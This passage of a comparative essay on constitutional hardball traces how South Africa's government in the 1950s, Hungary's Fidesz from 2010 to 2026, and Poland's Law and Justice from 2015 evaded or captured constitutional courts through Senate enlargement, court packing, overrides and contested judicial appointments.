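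The Coloured vote still decided seats. Some 40,000 to 50,000 Coloured men remained on the voters' roll. At the 1948 election, which brought the National Party to power on a programme of apartheid, the United Party won 27 seats in the Cape, 12 of them with the help of Coloured votes, and the National Party won 26.

### Ordinary majorities and the Harris case

In March 1951 the government of D. F. Malan introduced a bill to put Coloured voters on a separate roll, from which they would elect four white members of the lower house, the House of Assembly. Malan's lawyers argued that the two-thirds rule was obsolete. The Statute of Westminster, a British law of 1931, had given South Africa's Parliament full power to change British laws that applied there, and the South Africa Act was one of them. The Appellate Division, the country's highest court, had also held in *Ndlwana v Hofmeyr*, a challenge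 to the 1936 law, that courts could not annul an Act of a sovereign parliament because of the procedure used to pass it. The Speaker of the Assembly agreed that the entrenched clauses no longer bound Parliament, so the two houses voted separately.

The Assembly passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by 74 votes to 64, and the Senate passed it by 21 to 16. The combined 95 votes in favour were fewer than 138, which was two thirds of the 207 members of both houses (159 in the Assembly and 48 in the Senate).

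Four Coloured voters sued. On 20 March 1952, in *Harris and Others v. Minister of the Interior and Another*, all five judges who heard the appeal held the Act invalid. They rejected the government's claim that voters on a separate roll had lost nothing. Chief Justice Albert Centlivres accepted that South Africa was fully sovereign and that its Parliament could end the common roll, but he held that the meaning of "Parliament" depended on the subject. For most subjects it meant two houses voting separately by simple majority, but for the entrenched subjects it meant the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority. The case summary *Minister of the Interior v Harris* quotes his view that "legal sovereignty may be divided between two authorities". On this reasoning, the Statute of Westminster had given its new powers to Parliament as the 1909 Act defined it, including the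 special procedure. The judges overruled *Ndlwana* because the court had heard no argument on the point in that case.

### A court made of legislators

Malan announced the same day that he would not accept the ruling. In a statement quoted in liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*, he objected to "an appointed judicial authority" testing the laws of elected representatives. His government then passed the High Court of Parliament Act, again by ordinary majorities. The Act made the members of both houses a court that could overturn, by simple majority, any Appellate Division judgment that declared an Act of Parliament invalid. A committee of six government and four opposition members was to hear each case first, but the opposition members resigned before it met.

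*Time* magazine, in *How High Is Supreme*, described 99 Nationalist members gathering in the old council hall in Pretoria and greeting each other as "Mister Judge". On 27 August 1952 they reversed the *Harris* decision.

Two days later the Cape division of the Supreme Court struck down the new Act, and on 13 November the Appellate Division unanimously agreed. The judges reasoned that the entrenched clauses gave voters a right, and that such a right implied access to a court that could test laws against it. Because the High Court of Parliament was Parliament under another name, it had only Parliament's powers and could not change the entrenched clauses without a two-thirds majority.

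Malan had left all the judges in their posts and given the final decision to people who already supported him. This was quicker than packing the court, but the judges could easily see what he was doing, because the majority that had passed the law was now reviewing it.

The government still insisted that both rulings were wrong, but it obeyed them. An election was due in 1953, and if officials had held it on separate rolls, the courts might have annulled the Cape results and made the new Parliament's legal standing doubtful. Coloured voters voted on the common roll, and the National Party still grew from 79 seats to 94.

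### The search for two thirds

Malan then tried to win over enough opposition members to use the proper procedure. He fell 16 votes short at a joint sitting in September 1953, according to *Cape Voting Bill* (1953) in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*.

Malan next planned to divide the Appellate Division. A separate Court of Constitutional Appeal, with a president and four judges, would hear challenges to Acts of Parliament, and its decisions would be final. The existing judges would keep their posts and their civil and criminal cases, so the plan would have replaced the whole bench for one subject without removing anyone. The *Press* reported that people generally expected Malan to fill the new court with judges likely to support him. *The Senate Farce*, a 1959 article by the South African political correspondent Uys, recounts that Malan withdrew the bill when a group of United Party rebels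 could not find him enough votes for a two-thirds majority. In 1954 another joint sitting rejected another franchise bill. Malan retired later that year, and J. G. Strijdom succeeded him.

### The two enlargements of 1955

Neither the number of appeal judges nor the composition of the Senate was among the entrenched subjects. Strijdom changed both by ordinary law.

The Appellate Division Quorum Act required eleven judges to sit in any appeal about the validity of an Act of Parliament. Five had decided *Harris*, so eleven was the smallest bench on which new judges could outvote all the old ones, six to five. The quorum mattered as much as the extra posts, because if Strijdom had only created new judgeships, five of the older judges might still have heard a constitutional case by themselves.

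The Senate Act then enlarged the upper house and changed how its members were chosen. *The South African Senate* (Beinart, 1957) explains that the founders had meant the Senate to be, among other things, a guardian of the constitution and of the interests of races without full representation in the Assembly. Before the Act, each of the four provinces had eight senators, elected by proportional representation by members of the Assembly and the provincial council. The Act tied the number of senators to the size of each province's electoral college, with a minimum of eight. The Transvaal now had 27 and the Cape 22, while Natal and the Orange Free State stayed at eight. The Act also gave all of a province's seats to the party with a majority there. The National Party had a majority everywhere except Natal, so it took 57 of the 65 provincial seats. The government also doubled the number of senators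 it nominated itself.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Senators elected by the provinces | 32 | 65 |
| Senators nominated by the government | 8 | 16 |
| Senators representing Africans | 4 | 4 |
| Senators for South West Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Total senators | 48 | 89 |
| Government supporters in the Senate | 30 | 77 |
| Government supporters in the Assembly (of 159) | 94 | 94 |
| Government votes in a joint sitting | 124 of 207 | 171 of 248 |
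| Votes needed for two thirds | 138 | 166 |

When the bill appeared, the *Press* calculated in *Upper House in Africa* (1955) that the government, which had been 14 votes short, would have five to spare.

The Act worked because it both expanded the Senate and cut the number of opposition senators from 18 to 12. Neither change would have been enough alone. If all 41 new seats had gone to government supporters and the other 48 had stayed as they were, the government would have had 165 votes, one too few. If the new voting method had been used in a Senate of the old size, the opposition would have kept Natal's eight senators and the four who represented Africans, leaving the government with 36 senators and 130 votes, eight too few.

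None of this required a two-thirds majority. The old Senate approved the bill by 24 votes to 15 in June 1955, as the *Press* reported in *Senate Bill Passed* (1955). Opposition outside Parliament was considerable. The women of the Black Sash, a movement named after the sashes they wore, kept silent vigils wherever cabinet ministers appeared. South African History Online's *18 May 1956* reports that thirteen lecturers at the University of Pretoria, all National Party supporters, signed a petition against the Senate's enlargement. Even a columnist for the Nationalist newspaper *Die Burger*, whom Uys quotes, called the Act "abnormal machinery necessitated by an abnormal situation".

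The two houses met together in February 1956. On the first day they defeated an opposition amendment by 170 votes to 65, according to the *Press* report *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956). The 170 votes were four more than the government would need at the final reading. The Labour leader, Alexander Hepple, called the sitting "a packed Parliament and a fraud", refused to withdraw the remark and walked out with his party. The resulting South Africa Act Amendment Act revived the 1951 law and ended the special protection of the Cape franchise, but kept the protection of the two white languages.

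### Collins v Minister of the Interior

The United Party challenged the Senate Act and the Amendment Act in the names of two Coloured voters. Its lawyers argued that the entrenched clauses could be an effective guarantee only if they implied some limit on Parliament's power to remake the Senate. Horrell records in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* that the Cape court unanimously rejected this argument in May 1956, and the Appellate Division rejected it in November by ten votes to one.

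Centlivres, who had written the 1952 judgment against the government, was now in the majority. He considered the two Acts separately. The Senate Act no doubt supplied the two-thirds majority, but it did not affect anyone's right to vote, and the South Africa Act expressly allowed Parliament to change how the Senate was made up. The Amendment Act did take the right away, but two thirds of the members of both houses had voted for it, as section 152 required. He concluded that Parliament had the power to take each step and that its reason for doing so made no difference.

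Justice Oliver Schreiner, another of the *Harris* judges, dissented. He noted that the government did not seriously dispute that it had remade the Senate solely to obtain the two-thirds majority. The new Senate was as certain to provide that majority as if the Act had named its members. In his view, a Senate put together for that purpose was "not a House of Parliament within the meaning of the proviso", the part of section 152 that required a joint sitting.

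The government would have won without the extra judges, unless their presence changed the older judges' minds. Schreiner was the only dissenter, so every other judge who remained from before the enlargement voted to uphold the Acts. Judges who expected to be outvoted may have had less reason to attempt a bold argument against the Acts. But the Cape court, which Strijdom had not enlarged and which had struck down the High Court of Parliament in 1952, reached the same conclusion. That suggests the government's legal argument persuaded judges on its merits, although the Cape judges also knew which court would hear the appeal. Uys thought Strijdom had enlarged the court as a precaution. In 1955 Strijdom could not have known that the judges who had twice ruled unanimously against the government would treat the Senate differently.

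Coloured voters first elected their separate representatives in 1958. Parliament abolished even those seats with effect from 1970.

### Whether two lawful steps can evade a special majority

The wording of the 1909 Act strongly supports the *Collins* majority. Section 152 listed the provisions that could be amended only by a two-thirds majority, and for a limited period these included the provisions fixing the number of members of the Assembly. The drafters had therefore considered entrenching the composition of a house, and did so for the Assembly but not the Senate. A judge who adds the Senate to the list is arguably amending the constitution without the required majority.

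The decision in *Collins* is harder to reconcile with the court's own 1952 judgment on the High Court of Parliament. In 1952 the judges had inferred that voters could have laws tested in a court, although the Act of 1909 did not expressly say so, because the guarantee would otherwise be ineffective. The applicants in *Collins* asked for another inference of the same kind. Centlivres could reply that nobody had ever obtained a two-thirds majority in 1952, whereas the government had in 1956. That reply is sound if the special majority concerns only the number of votes. Schreiner assumed that it was also meant to make the government obtain the consent of people it had not chosen for the purpose. If a government can choose who casts the extra votes, a two-thirds rule requires only two successive simple majorities, with some delay between them.

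Schreiner's test also has difficulties, because it depends on purpose. A government that enlarges a chamber for a plausible reason and waits a few years before using its new majority would probably pass. Parliament had added four senators for South West Africa in 1949, and all four seats went to government supporters in the new Senate. A judge would have struggled to call these seats a device, because the territory's claim to representation was at least an independent reason for creating them. *Collins* was an unusually easy case for a test of purpose because the government barely denied its aim. Parliament confirmed that aim in 1960, when it shrank the Senate and restored proportional representation.

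Schreiner's wording largely avoids the further objection that striking down the Senate Act would have cast doubt on every law the new Senate had passed. He denied that the chamber was a house of Parliament for the purposes of the joint sitting, so it could presumably still have passed ordinary laws.

Defenders of the government appealed to democracy. The government had won two elections, and its interior minister, T. E. Dönges, had argued in 1952 that the electorate's will should determine which laws were valid. But the electorate was overwhelmingly white, and the clause existed to protect people whom most of that electorate had reason to exclude. *South Africa and the Rule of Law* (1960), a report on apartheid by the International Commission of Jurists, an international lawyers' organisation, held that a law's formal correctness does not by itself satisfy the rule of law. That standard gives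 grounds for condemning what Parliament did, but it does not settle whether the judges had authority to stop it, and ten of the eleven thought they had none.

The drafters of 1909 closed one way around the two-thirds rule by applying it to section 152 itself. They could have blocked Strijdom's route in the same way, by requiring a two-thirds vote to change the number of senators or how they were chosen. But that would also have made it very hard for later majorities to reform the Senate for honest reasons.

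## Hungary's Constitutional Court under Fidesz, 2010–2026

Viktor Orbán's conservative party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democrat ally won a two-thirds majority in a single Hungarian election in April 2010, whereas South Africa's government had needed five years and a remade Senate to get one. Hungary's parliament has only one chamber, and two thirds of its members could amend the constitution or write a new one. If the Constitutional Court struck down a law, the government could keep it by writing it into the constitution, and it did so several times. Vincze (2017), in *Wrestling with Constitutionalism*, describes the constitution of these years as part of the "political tool-kit". Although Fidesz could already override the court, it also spent three years building a majority of its own judges there.

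A party with a two-thirds majority might still want a friendly court. Such a court spares the government the trouble of overriding judges in public, and its approval can make controversial laws look lawful. The judges the party chose can also stay on the bench after it loses that majority or loses power altogether.

### Appointing judges without the opposition

Hungary created its Constitutional Court in 1989, during the negotiations that ended communist rule. Szente (2016) writes in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court* that it soon became the strongest check on governments. Anyone could ask it to review a statute, even without a personal interest in the matter, so nearly every important law came before it. Its first president, László Sólyom, wrote of an "invisible constitution", meaning the principles behind the written text. The judges used such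 principles to settle questions the parties could not agree on.

Parliament elected the court's eleven judges by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms, which it could renew once. Candidates first had to be nominated by a committee on which government and opposition had equal weight. This let the opposition block candidates even when a single bloc held two thirds of the seats and could win the vote alone. In June 2010 Fidesz amended the constitution so that parties sat on the committee in proportion to their strength in parliament. From then on it could nominate and elect judges without anyone else's consent.

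Fidesz filled two vacant seats in July. One went to István Stumpf, who had run the prime minister's office during Orbán's first government, from 1998 to 2002, according to his biography on the Constitutional Court of Hungary's website, *István Stumpf*. The other went to Mihály Bihari, a former Socialist member of parliament who had already served on the Court. In 2011 parliament raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen and elected five more, who took office on 1 September. Four filled the new seats, and the fifth replaced a judge who had left in 2010. The law barred people who had been ministers or party leaders in the previous four years from becoming judges, but it did not bar ordinary members of parliament. Szente notes that in 2011 a politician moved straight from parliament to the Court for the first time.

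The government said the Court needed more judges because its workload would grow once the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, let individuals complain to the Court that the state had violated their rights. This was a plausible reason for adding seats, although the Fundamental Law also ended the public's right to challenge any statute, which had brought the Court a great deal of work. A heavier workload would not justify excluding the opposition from the choice of judges.

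Parliament also took over the election of the Court's president, whom the judges had previously chosen themselves. Germany's parliament has a similar power, but in Hungary the governing parties could use it without compromising with anyone. Fidesz made this change by amending the old constitution instead of waiting for the Fundamental Law to take effect in January 2012. Szente points out that if it had waited, the existing judges could have elected their own president for another three years.

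The Fundamental Law lengthened judges' terms to twelve years and ended re-election. Szente considers these changes the only improvements in the package, and in isolation they are improvements, because a judge who cannot be re-elected has less reason to please parliament. But Fidesz alone now chose the judges, so the longer terms also extended its influence.

### Removing budget and tax laws from review

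The first open clash came after the new nomination rule. In 2010 parliament imposed a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments in the public sector, including payments already received. The Court annulled the retroactive tax on 28 October. The governing majority responded by barring the Court from reviewing laws on the budget, taxes, duties, pensions and other payments to the state, except for violations of the right to life and human dignity, the protection of personal data, freedom of thought, conscience and religion, or rights connected with citizenship.

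Parliament also amended the constitution to allow retroactive taxation and passed the tax again. In May 2011 the Court struck it down a second time for violating human dignity, one of the few grounds still open to the Court. The judges accepted only a third version, which applied no earlier than the start of the current tax year.

Szente thinks the restriction began as revenge but soon became useful for other purposes. The government was taking over private pension funds. If the Court had stopped it, the budget deficit could reportedly have reached about 7 per cent of national income, above the 3 per cent that Hungary had promised the European Union. Parliament had presented the restriction as temporary, but the Fundamental Law kept it in force for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income.

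### April 2013: a majority of new judges

Fidesz alone had chosen seven of the fifteen judges who sat from September 2011. Conservative parties had nominated three of the other eight under the old rule, bringing the total of conservative nominees to ten. The Court nevertheless continued to strike down important laws. Under the old rule, the opposition could veto candidates it considered extreme or unqualified, and the judges appointed did not reliably vote for the side that had nominated them.

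Fidesz's choices became a majority in April 2013, after Bihari and András Holló, a left-wing nominee, had retired. László Salamon replaced Bihari, which left the count unchanged because Fidesz had chosen both. Imre Juhász replaced Holló, raising the number of Fidesz choices from seven to eight. The table compares the actual bench with a Court that had stayed at eleven seats, assuming the same departure dates.

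| Date | Judges from before 2010 | Judges elected by Fidesz alone | The same split with eleven seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 9 | 2 | 9 to 2 |
| September 2011 | 8 | 7 | 8 to 3 |
| April 2013 | 7 | 8 | 7 to 4 |
| End of 2014 | 4 | 11 | 4 to 7 |

On these assumptions, the four extra seats gave Fidesz its majority on the court about a year and a half sooner. Without them, Fidesz would have had to win another two-thirds majority in parliament in 2014 to get the same result through retirements. The nomination rule mattered more than the enlargement, because under the old rule the opposition could have vetoed every new judge, however many seats the court had.

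### The Fourth Amendment

Before Fidesz appointees held a majority on the Court, the party responded to unwelcome rulings by amending the constitution. In December 2012 the Court annulled much of the Transitional Provisions, a document in which parliament had labeled permanent rules as temporary. The judges ruled on formal grounds but suggested they might one day review the content of constitutional amendments as well as the procedure for passing them.

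Parliament adopted the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 11 March 2013. It put into the constitution several rules that the Court had recently struck down:

- In November 2012 the Court had annulled a law that made sleeping rough an offence. The amendment allowed such laws.
- In December it had annulled a definition of the family that left out, among others, unmarried couples without children. The amendment based family ties on marriage or on the relationship between parents and children.
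- In January 2013 it had annulled limits on political advertising during election campaigns. The amendment allowed limits of this kind.
- On 1 March it had annulled rules under which parliament decided which religious communities counted as churches. Ten days later the amendment gave parliament that power.

It also allowed the Court to review constitutional amendments only for whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. The Court would remain largely unable to review budget and tax laws passed in years of high debt, even after the debt fell. The government maintained that once the debt fell, the Court could review these laws in full and annul them for the future. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, could not find that meaning in the English translation.

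The most unusual clause repealed the Court's rulings from before 2012 but preserved their legal effects, so laws that the Court had annulled did not come back into force. An early draft would have forbidden anyone to consider those rulings when interpreting the Fundamental Law, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Main Concerns Regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013). The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) described the final text as still practically a ban on citing them.

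The government said it was freeing the judges to reach the same conclusions as before or develop new ones, without being tied to a constitution that no longer existed. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) replied that the judges already had this freedom, because a constitutional court can depart from its earlier decisions if it gives reasons. In May 2012 the Hungarian judges had said they would rely on old rulings only where the old and new constitutional texts were similar enough. The Commission worried most about ordinary courts, which had used the old rulings as guidance and could not quickly replace them.

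The clause did less damage than its critics had feared, at least at first. By June 2013 the Court was citing its older rulings again, but it no longer had a duty to explain why it departed from them. That duty would have been awkward for a new majority that wanted different results.

Ministers defended the amendment by saying that the Court itself had obliged parliament to move the annulled Transitional Provisions into the Fundamental Law. The Commission answered that the judges had told parliament only to decide which of the rules it still needed and what kind of law they belonged in. In its reply to the Commission, the Government of Hungary (2013) also denied reversing the family ruling, insisting that the new clause did not define the family, so ordinary laws could still protect other relationships.

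A better argument was that parliaments are entitled to respond to court rulings by amending the constitution, as Austria's had done repeatedly. The Commission agreed that amendment is a proper counterweight to judges, but wanted careful preparation, wide debate and broad agreement each time. It also pointed out that Austria's Constitutional Court had eventually annulled a constitutional provision that shielded a law from review. The Fourth Amendment stopped Hungary's Constitutional Court from doing the same. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, objected that the amendment "knowingly" included provisions that the Hungarian court had already found unconstitutional.

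### Overriding and capturing

A government overrides a court by changing the rule the judges apply. An override takes effect at once, but it settles only one question, is visible to everyone, and leaves the same judges to hear the next case. Capturing the court takes longer but affects every later case.

Fidesz could override the Court so easily because it held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. The constitution's drafters had set that threshold to force government and opposition to compromise, but it entrenched nothing against a bloc that could reach it without the opposition. The Venice Commission's *Hungary* (2013), a summary of its conclusions, called the Fourth Amendment a sign of "the abolition of the essential difference between constitution-making and ordinary politics".

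According to *Abusive Constitutionalism in Hungary* (2023), Orbán's governments first used formal amendments to dismantle the checks on their power, above all the Court, and then changed the system further. Court packing and overrides overlapped, which complicates that account a little. Fidesz changed the rule for nominating judges before it overrode any ruling, then used overrides to get what it wanted while it waited for judges to retire.

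### Retirement at 62

Fidesz used a different method on the ordinary courts. In 2011 parliament lowered the retirement age for their judges from 70 to 62, effective January 2012. Older judges had to leave within a year, many of them from senior posts. In Kosař and Šipulová's terms, this is emptying, and it becomes swapping once new judges fill the vacancies.

The Constitutional Court annulled the change in 2012 by eight votes to seven. Six of the seven dissenters were judges whom Fidesz alone had elected. Bihari was the only such judge who did not dissent, and the law would have survived if he had.

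In November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled against Hungary. The government said it wanted the same retirement age across the public service and more room for younger lawyers. The EU judges accepted both aims but held that lowering the retirement age so abruptly was disproportionate, and therefore unlawful age discrimination. They treated the case as a matter of employment law and did not decide whether the government was trying to control the courts. Parliament then replaced the sudden cut with a gradual reduction to 65.

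In December 2013, when its own judges held a majority on the Constitutional Court, Fidesz abolished the Court's age limit of 70. The timing suited the government, because the change allowed judges it had chosen to stay longer, after it had tried to shorten the careers of judges it had not chosen. There is also an innocent explanation for treating constitutional judges differently from other judges, since they serve fixed terms and the Court does not need an age limit to bring in new members.

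### How the new judges voted

Szente studied all 37 divided rulings of the full Court on the new majority's laws between the summer of 2010 and 2014. He scored a judge's position in each case as 1 if it favoured the government and 0 if it opposed it. Each judge's score is the average over the cases that judge took part in. The group averages in this table weight every judge equally.

| How the judges reached the Court | Judges | Average pro-government score |
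|---|---|---|
| Left-wing nominees under the old rule | 4 | 15% |
| Compromise candidate | 1 | 43% |
| Conservative nominees under the old rule | 3 | 53% |
| Elected by Fidesz alone, without Bihari | 8 | 81% |
| Bihari | 1 | 25% |

Conservative nominees from before 2010, whom the opposition could have vetoed, were much less loyal to the government than those from after 2010, although both groups had support from the same side of politics. The older group has only three members, however, and their support for the government varied widely, from 36 per cent of cases for Péter Kovács to 78 per cent for Barnabás Lenkovics. Among the newer judges, István Balsai, a former member of parliament, supported the government in 97 per cent of his cases, while Stumpf did so in only 45 per cent, although he moved closer to the government after his first two years.

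Szente left Bihari out of his 81 per cent average because Bihari was a former Socialist politician who had first joined the Court as a Socialist nominee. That makes sense in a study of political sympathies, but a measure of how well Fidesz predicted its judges' votes should include him, which lowers the average to 75 per cent.

The data have some weaknesses. The Court does not publish its votes, and judges who disagree need not write a dissent, so Szente could count only the disagreements they chose to make public. He also had to decide what each position meant politically, such as when the majority annulled a minor detail and a dissenter wanted to annul the whole law. He left out nine unanimous decisions, but adding those that fitted his method barely changed most of the scores.

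Deference to parliament is harder to rule out as an explanation of the scores. Every law in the sample came from the same government, so a judge who believed in deferring to parliament would look just like one who supported Fidesz. Szente replies that he found no consistent legal philosophy in either camp's opinions, and that the same judges took the same side whatever the subject. This evidence is reasonable but depends on his reading of the opinions. A sample that also included laws from a left-wing government would separate loyalty from deference much better. The left-wing nominees' scores are similarly ambiguous. They opposed the government in 85 per cent of their positions, which could mean that they were partisan or that many of the laws were unconstitutional, as European institutions often said.

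The Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee examined fewer rulings but compared the Court before and after its majority changed in April 2013. Their *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's “One-Party Elected” Constitutional Court Judges* (2015) covers 23 politically important decisions from late 2011 to 2014. The government won none of the ten decided before the change and ten of the thirteen decided after it.

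This contrast overstates the effect of the new judges. The organisations picked the cases themselves, judged what the government probably wanted, and had publicly opposed many of the laws. The Fourth Amendment had also changed the constitution a few weeks before the majority shifted. In May 2013 the Court followed that amendment's own text in declining to review its content, and only four judges dissented.

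The study's list of dissents shows how the seven older judges would have decided the same cases by themselves. Most of them did not dissent in six of the government's ten victories. The newer judges changed the outcome in the other four, which concerned the formation of parliamentary groups, the speech of members of parliament, the placing of election posters, and the election of Budapest's city assembly. All four were about the rules of political competition, where a governing party has most to gain from a friendly court. The sample is small, and the older judges might have argued differently on a bench of their own, but the pattern suggests that capture mattered most in a narrow and important class of cases.

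The government also lost three times after April 2013. The Court ruled against parts of the new laws on how the courts were run, against the power to transfer cases from one court to another, and against a limit on criticism of public figures. In the last case, decided in 2014, seven judges dissented, including six elected by Fidesz. Stumpf and Péter Szalay, also elected by Fidesz, formed the majority with six of the older judges. Fidesz's judges had a majority of only one, so a single defection could defeat the government. By the end of 2014 Fidesz had elected eleven of the judges, and the government could win even if three of them voted against it.

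### The case for a weaker court

Orbán's supporters could reasonably complain that the old Court had taken too much power. Unelected judges had built up a large body of law from unwritten principles, and the constitution they were interpreting was temporary by its own terms. In *The Hungarian Constitutional Court's Place in the Constitutional System of Hungary*, Stumpf summarised criticisms of this activism and connected them with political constitutionalism, the view that elected politicians should have more responsibility for constitutional questions and judges less. Some of the reforms also have defenders outside the government. In *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, Spuller considers it justified to end the rule that any member of the public could challenge any law.

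Political constitutionalism can support narrower powers for judges, and perhaps an occasional override, but it gives no reason to let one party pick all the judges. If elected politicians should settle these questions, that includes opposition politicians, who are also elected and had a say under the old committee.

### Why Fidesz wanted the Court as well

The wish to avoid visible conflict only partly explains what happened. Fidesz changed the nomination rule four months before the Court's first severance-tax ruling, so it was not reacting to a series of embarrassing defeats, though it may have expected them. It then openly overrode the Court for nearly three years. Still, the criticism had some effect. In June 2013 the government announced that it would abandon the transfer of cases between courts, along with a special tax that the Fourth Amendment had allowed it to levy when court judgments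 cost the state money. A government has fewer disputes of this kind when the court rarely rules against it.

Roosevelt objected to seeking a constitutional amendment because its meaning would still depend on the judges. Overrides have the same problem, as the severance tax shows most clearly. Parliament restricted the Court's powers and amended the constitution, but hostile judges still found a ground for annulling the tax. By December 2012 they were hinting that they might review constitutional amendments.

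A friendly court can also do things that are difficult to do by amendment. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau use the term "abusive judicial review" for a subverted court that attacks the minimum conditions of democracy. Kuhrner, who applies the idea to Hungary, writes that such a court may help an authoritarian or illiberal government or make it look legitimate. In its 2014 election rulings, the Court approved contested rules, although it is hard to tell whether this persuaded anyone who was not already on the government's side. The practical help is easier to see. The Court later allowed state bodies to challenge judgments of the ordinary courts by claiming that their own rights had been infringed, and parliament wrote this into law in 2019. This gave state bodies a way to contest individual lawsuits they had lost, which would be impractical to do by amending the constitution each time.

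Fidesz narrowly lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in early 2015. In November 2016, during a dispute over the relocation of asylum seekers, it fell two votes short of passing an amendment to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity" against the European Union. Within weeks the Court held that it could review whether the use of EU powers infringed that identity, achieving through interpretation much of what the failed amendment would have done. Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority in 2018 and then passed an amendment on the subject.

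A loyal court should be even more useful to a party after it loses an election. Hungary has a class of statutes, now called cardinal laws, that parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. They cover subjects such as elections, the justice system and the Constitutional Court itself, according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. A new government with an ordinary majority could not have changed Fidesz's cardinal laws or elected its own judges without the opposition's help, and Fidesz's judges would have decided what those laws allowed. Fidesz and its ally had nominated all fifteen judges on the bench, according to *The Constitutional Court*, an undated page on The Orange Files, a website about Hungarian politics.

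Fidesz lost the April 2026 election by too wide a margin for this protection to work. The new Tisza party won 53 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats (Uitz, 2026, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*), more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. The electoral system that had given Fidesz the power to remake the Court now gave Tisza the same power. The Court's president ignored a 31 May deadline to resign (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2026), and by late June the government was planning to remove him by constitutional amendment, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, warned that the judges could still use the doctrine of constitutional identity against attempts to undo Fidesz's changes.

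## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal under Law and Justice, 2015–2023

The conservative party Law and Justice won Poland's parliamentary election of October 2015 with 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. It could pass ordinary laws alone, but a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the Sejm, or 307 if every member votes. In Hungary, Fidesz could respond to a ruling against it by writing the annulled law into the constitution. Law and Justice could not do this, so its only way around the constitution's limits was to control the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that interprets them.

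On paper, the Tribunal was harder to pack than the US Supreme Court. The Polish constitution fixes the number of judges at fifteen, so a government cannot add seats by ordinary law. The Sejm elects each judge for a single nine-year term, and a governing majority can fill any seat that falls vacant while it is in power without the opposition's consent. Law and Justice took control of the Tribunal at two weak points between a judge's election and first case. A new judge takes an oath before the president of Poland, and the president of the Tribunal then assigns cases.

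### Ten judges for five seats

The terms of five Tribunal judges ended late in 2015, three on 6 November and the others on 2 and 8 December. The centrist Civic Platform, which led the government, had reason to fear losing power after Andrzej Duda, the Law and Justice candidate, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on 10 May. Two days later Robert Kropiwnicki, a Civic Platform member of the Sejm, proposed adding a clause to a bill on the Tribunal so that the outgoing Sejm could fill all five seats. *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015-2016*, a report for the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed 2016), quotes his explanation that a new Sejm would not start electing judges until about February, which might leave the Tribunal short of a full bench. The Foundation warned the Senate in June that the outgoing Sejm had no right to fill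 the two December seats. The Senate kept the clause, and on 8 October, in its last session before the parliamentary election, the Sejm elected five judges.

Duda, by then president, swore in none of the five judges. On 25 November the new Sejm declared that all five elections had no legal effect. It cited no legal basis, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021). The Tribunal asked the Sejm to wait for a ruling, but on 2 December the Sejm elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night.

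The Tribunal ruled the next day that the right to fill a seat belongs to the Sejm in office when the seat falls vacant. The old Sejm's term had lasted until 11 November, so three of its choices were valid and two were not. The Tribunal added that Duda had to swear in the three without delay, because the constitution lets only the Sejm choose its members. On 9 December it held that the new Sejm could not fill the same three seats again, since that would have given the Tribunal eighteen judges.

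| Seat fell vacant | Elected in October | Elected in December | Valid choice | Who sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November (three seats) | Roman Hauser, Andrzej Jakubecki, Krzysztof Ślebzak | Lech Morawski, Henryk Cioch, Mariusz Muszyński | October | The December judges, from December 2016 |
| 2 December | Bronisław Sitek | Piotr Pszczółkowski | December | Pszczółkowski, from January 2016 |
| 8 December | Andrzej Sokala | Julia Przyłębska | December | Przyłębska, from January 2016 |

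Poles call Morawski, Cioch and Muszyński *dublerzy*, or stand-ins, because the Sejm elected them to seats that already had rightful holders. Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?*, a guide to the Tribunal's members, explains that the label also covers Justyn Piskorski and Jarosław Wyrembak, who took over Morawski's and Cioch's seats after the two men died in office. The rightful holders' nine-year terms ended in 2024, so judges elected to those seats since then are not stand-ins.

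In Kosař and Šipulová's terms, this was a swap, although the three judges who lost their seats had never served. If everyone had obeyed the December ruling, Law and Justice would have chosen two of the fifteen judges. Counting the three stand-ins, it had chosen five, still far from a majority.

### Quorum, case order and publication

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, refused to admit the stand-ins. In January 2016 he gave cases to Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska, which brought the number of working judges to twelve. Law and Justice had tried to remove him as president through its first law on the Tribunal, which it pushed through parliament in a week in November 2015, but the Tribunal annulled the provision that would have ended his term within three months. The Tribunal could not review the law's hasty passage because that required a full bench of at least nine judges. It had ten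 working judges at the time, and only eight were left after Rzepliński and his deputy withdrew from the case.

A second law, passed on 22 December 2015, changed how the Tribunal worked:

- A full bench, which would now hear most challenges to statutes, needed thirteen judges. With twelve at work, the Tribunal could not form one unless Rzepliński admitted a stand-in or Duda swore in one of the October judges.
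- A full bench needed a two-thirds majority to decide. If all fifteen seats were filled and the five judges chosen in December voted together, annulling a law would take every one of the ten older judges. If two of the older judges were missing, the other eight would fall one vote short of the nine required.
- The Tribunal had to hear cases in the order in which they arrived, so new laws would go into force long before it reached them. Szuleka and colleagues add that it also had to wait at least three months before a hearing, or six for a full bench.

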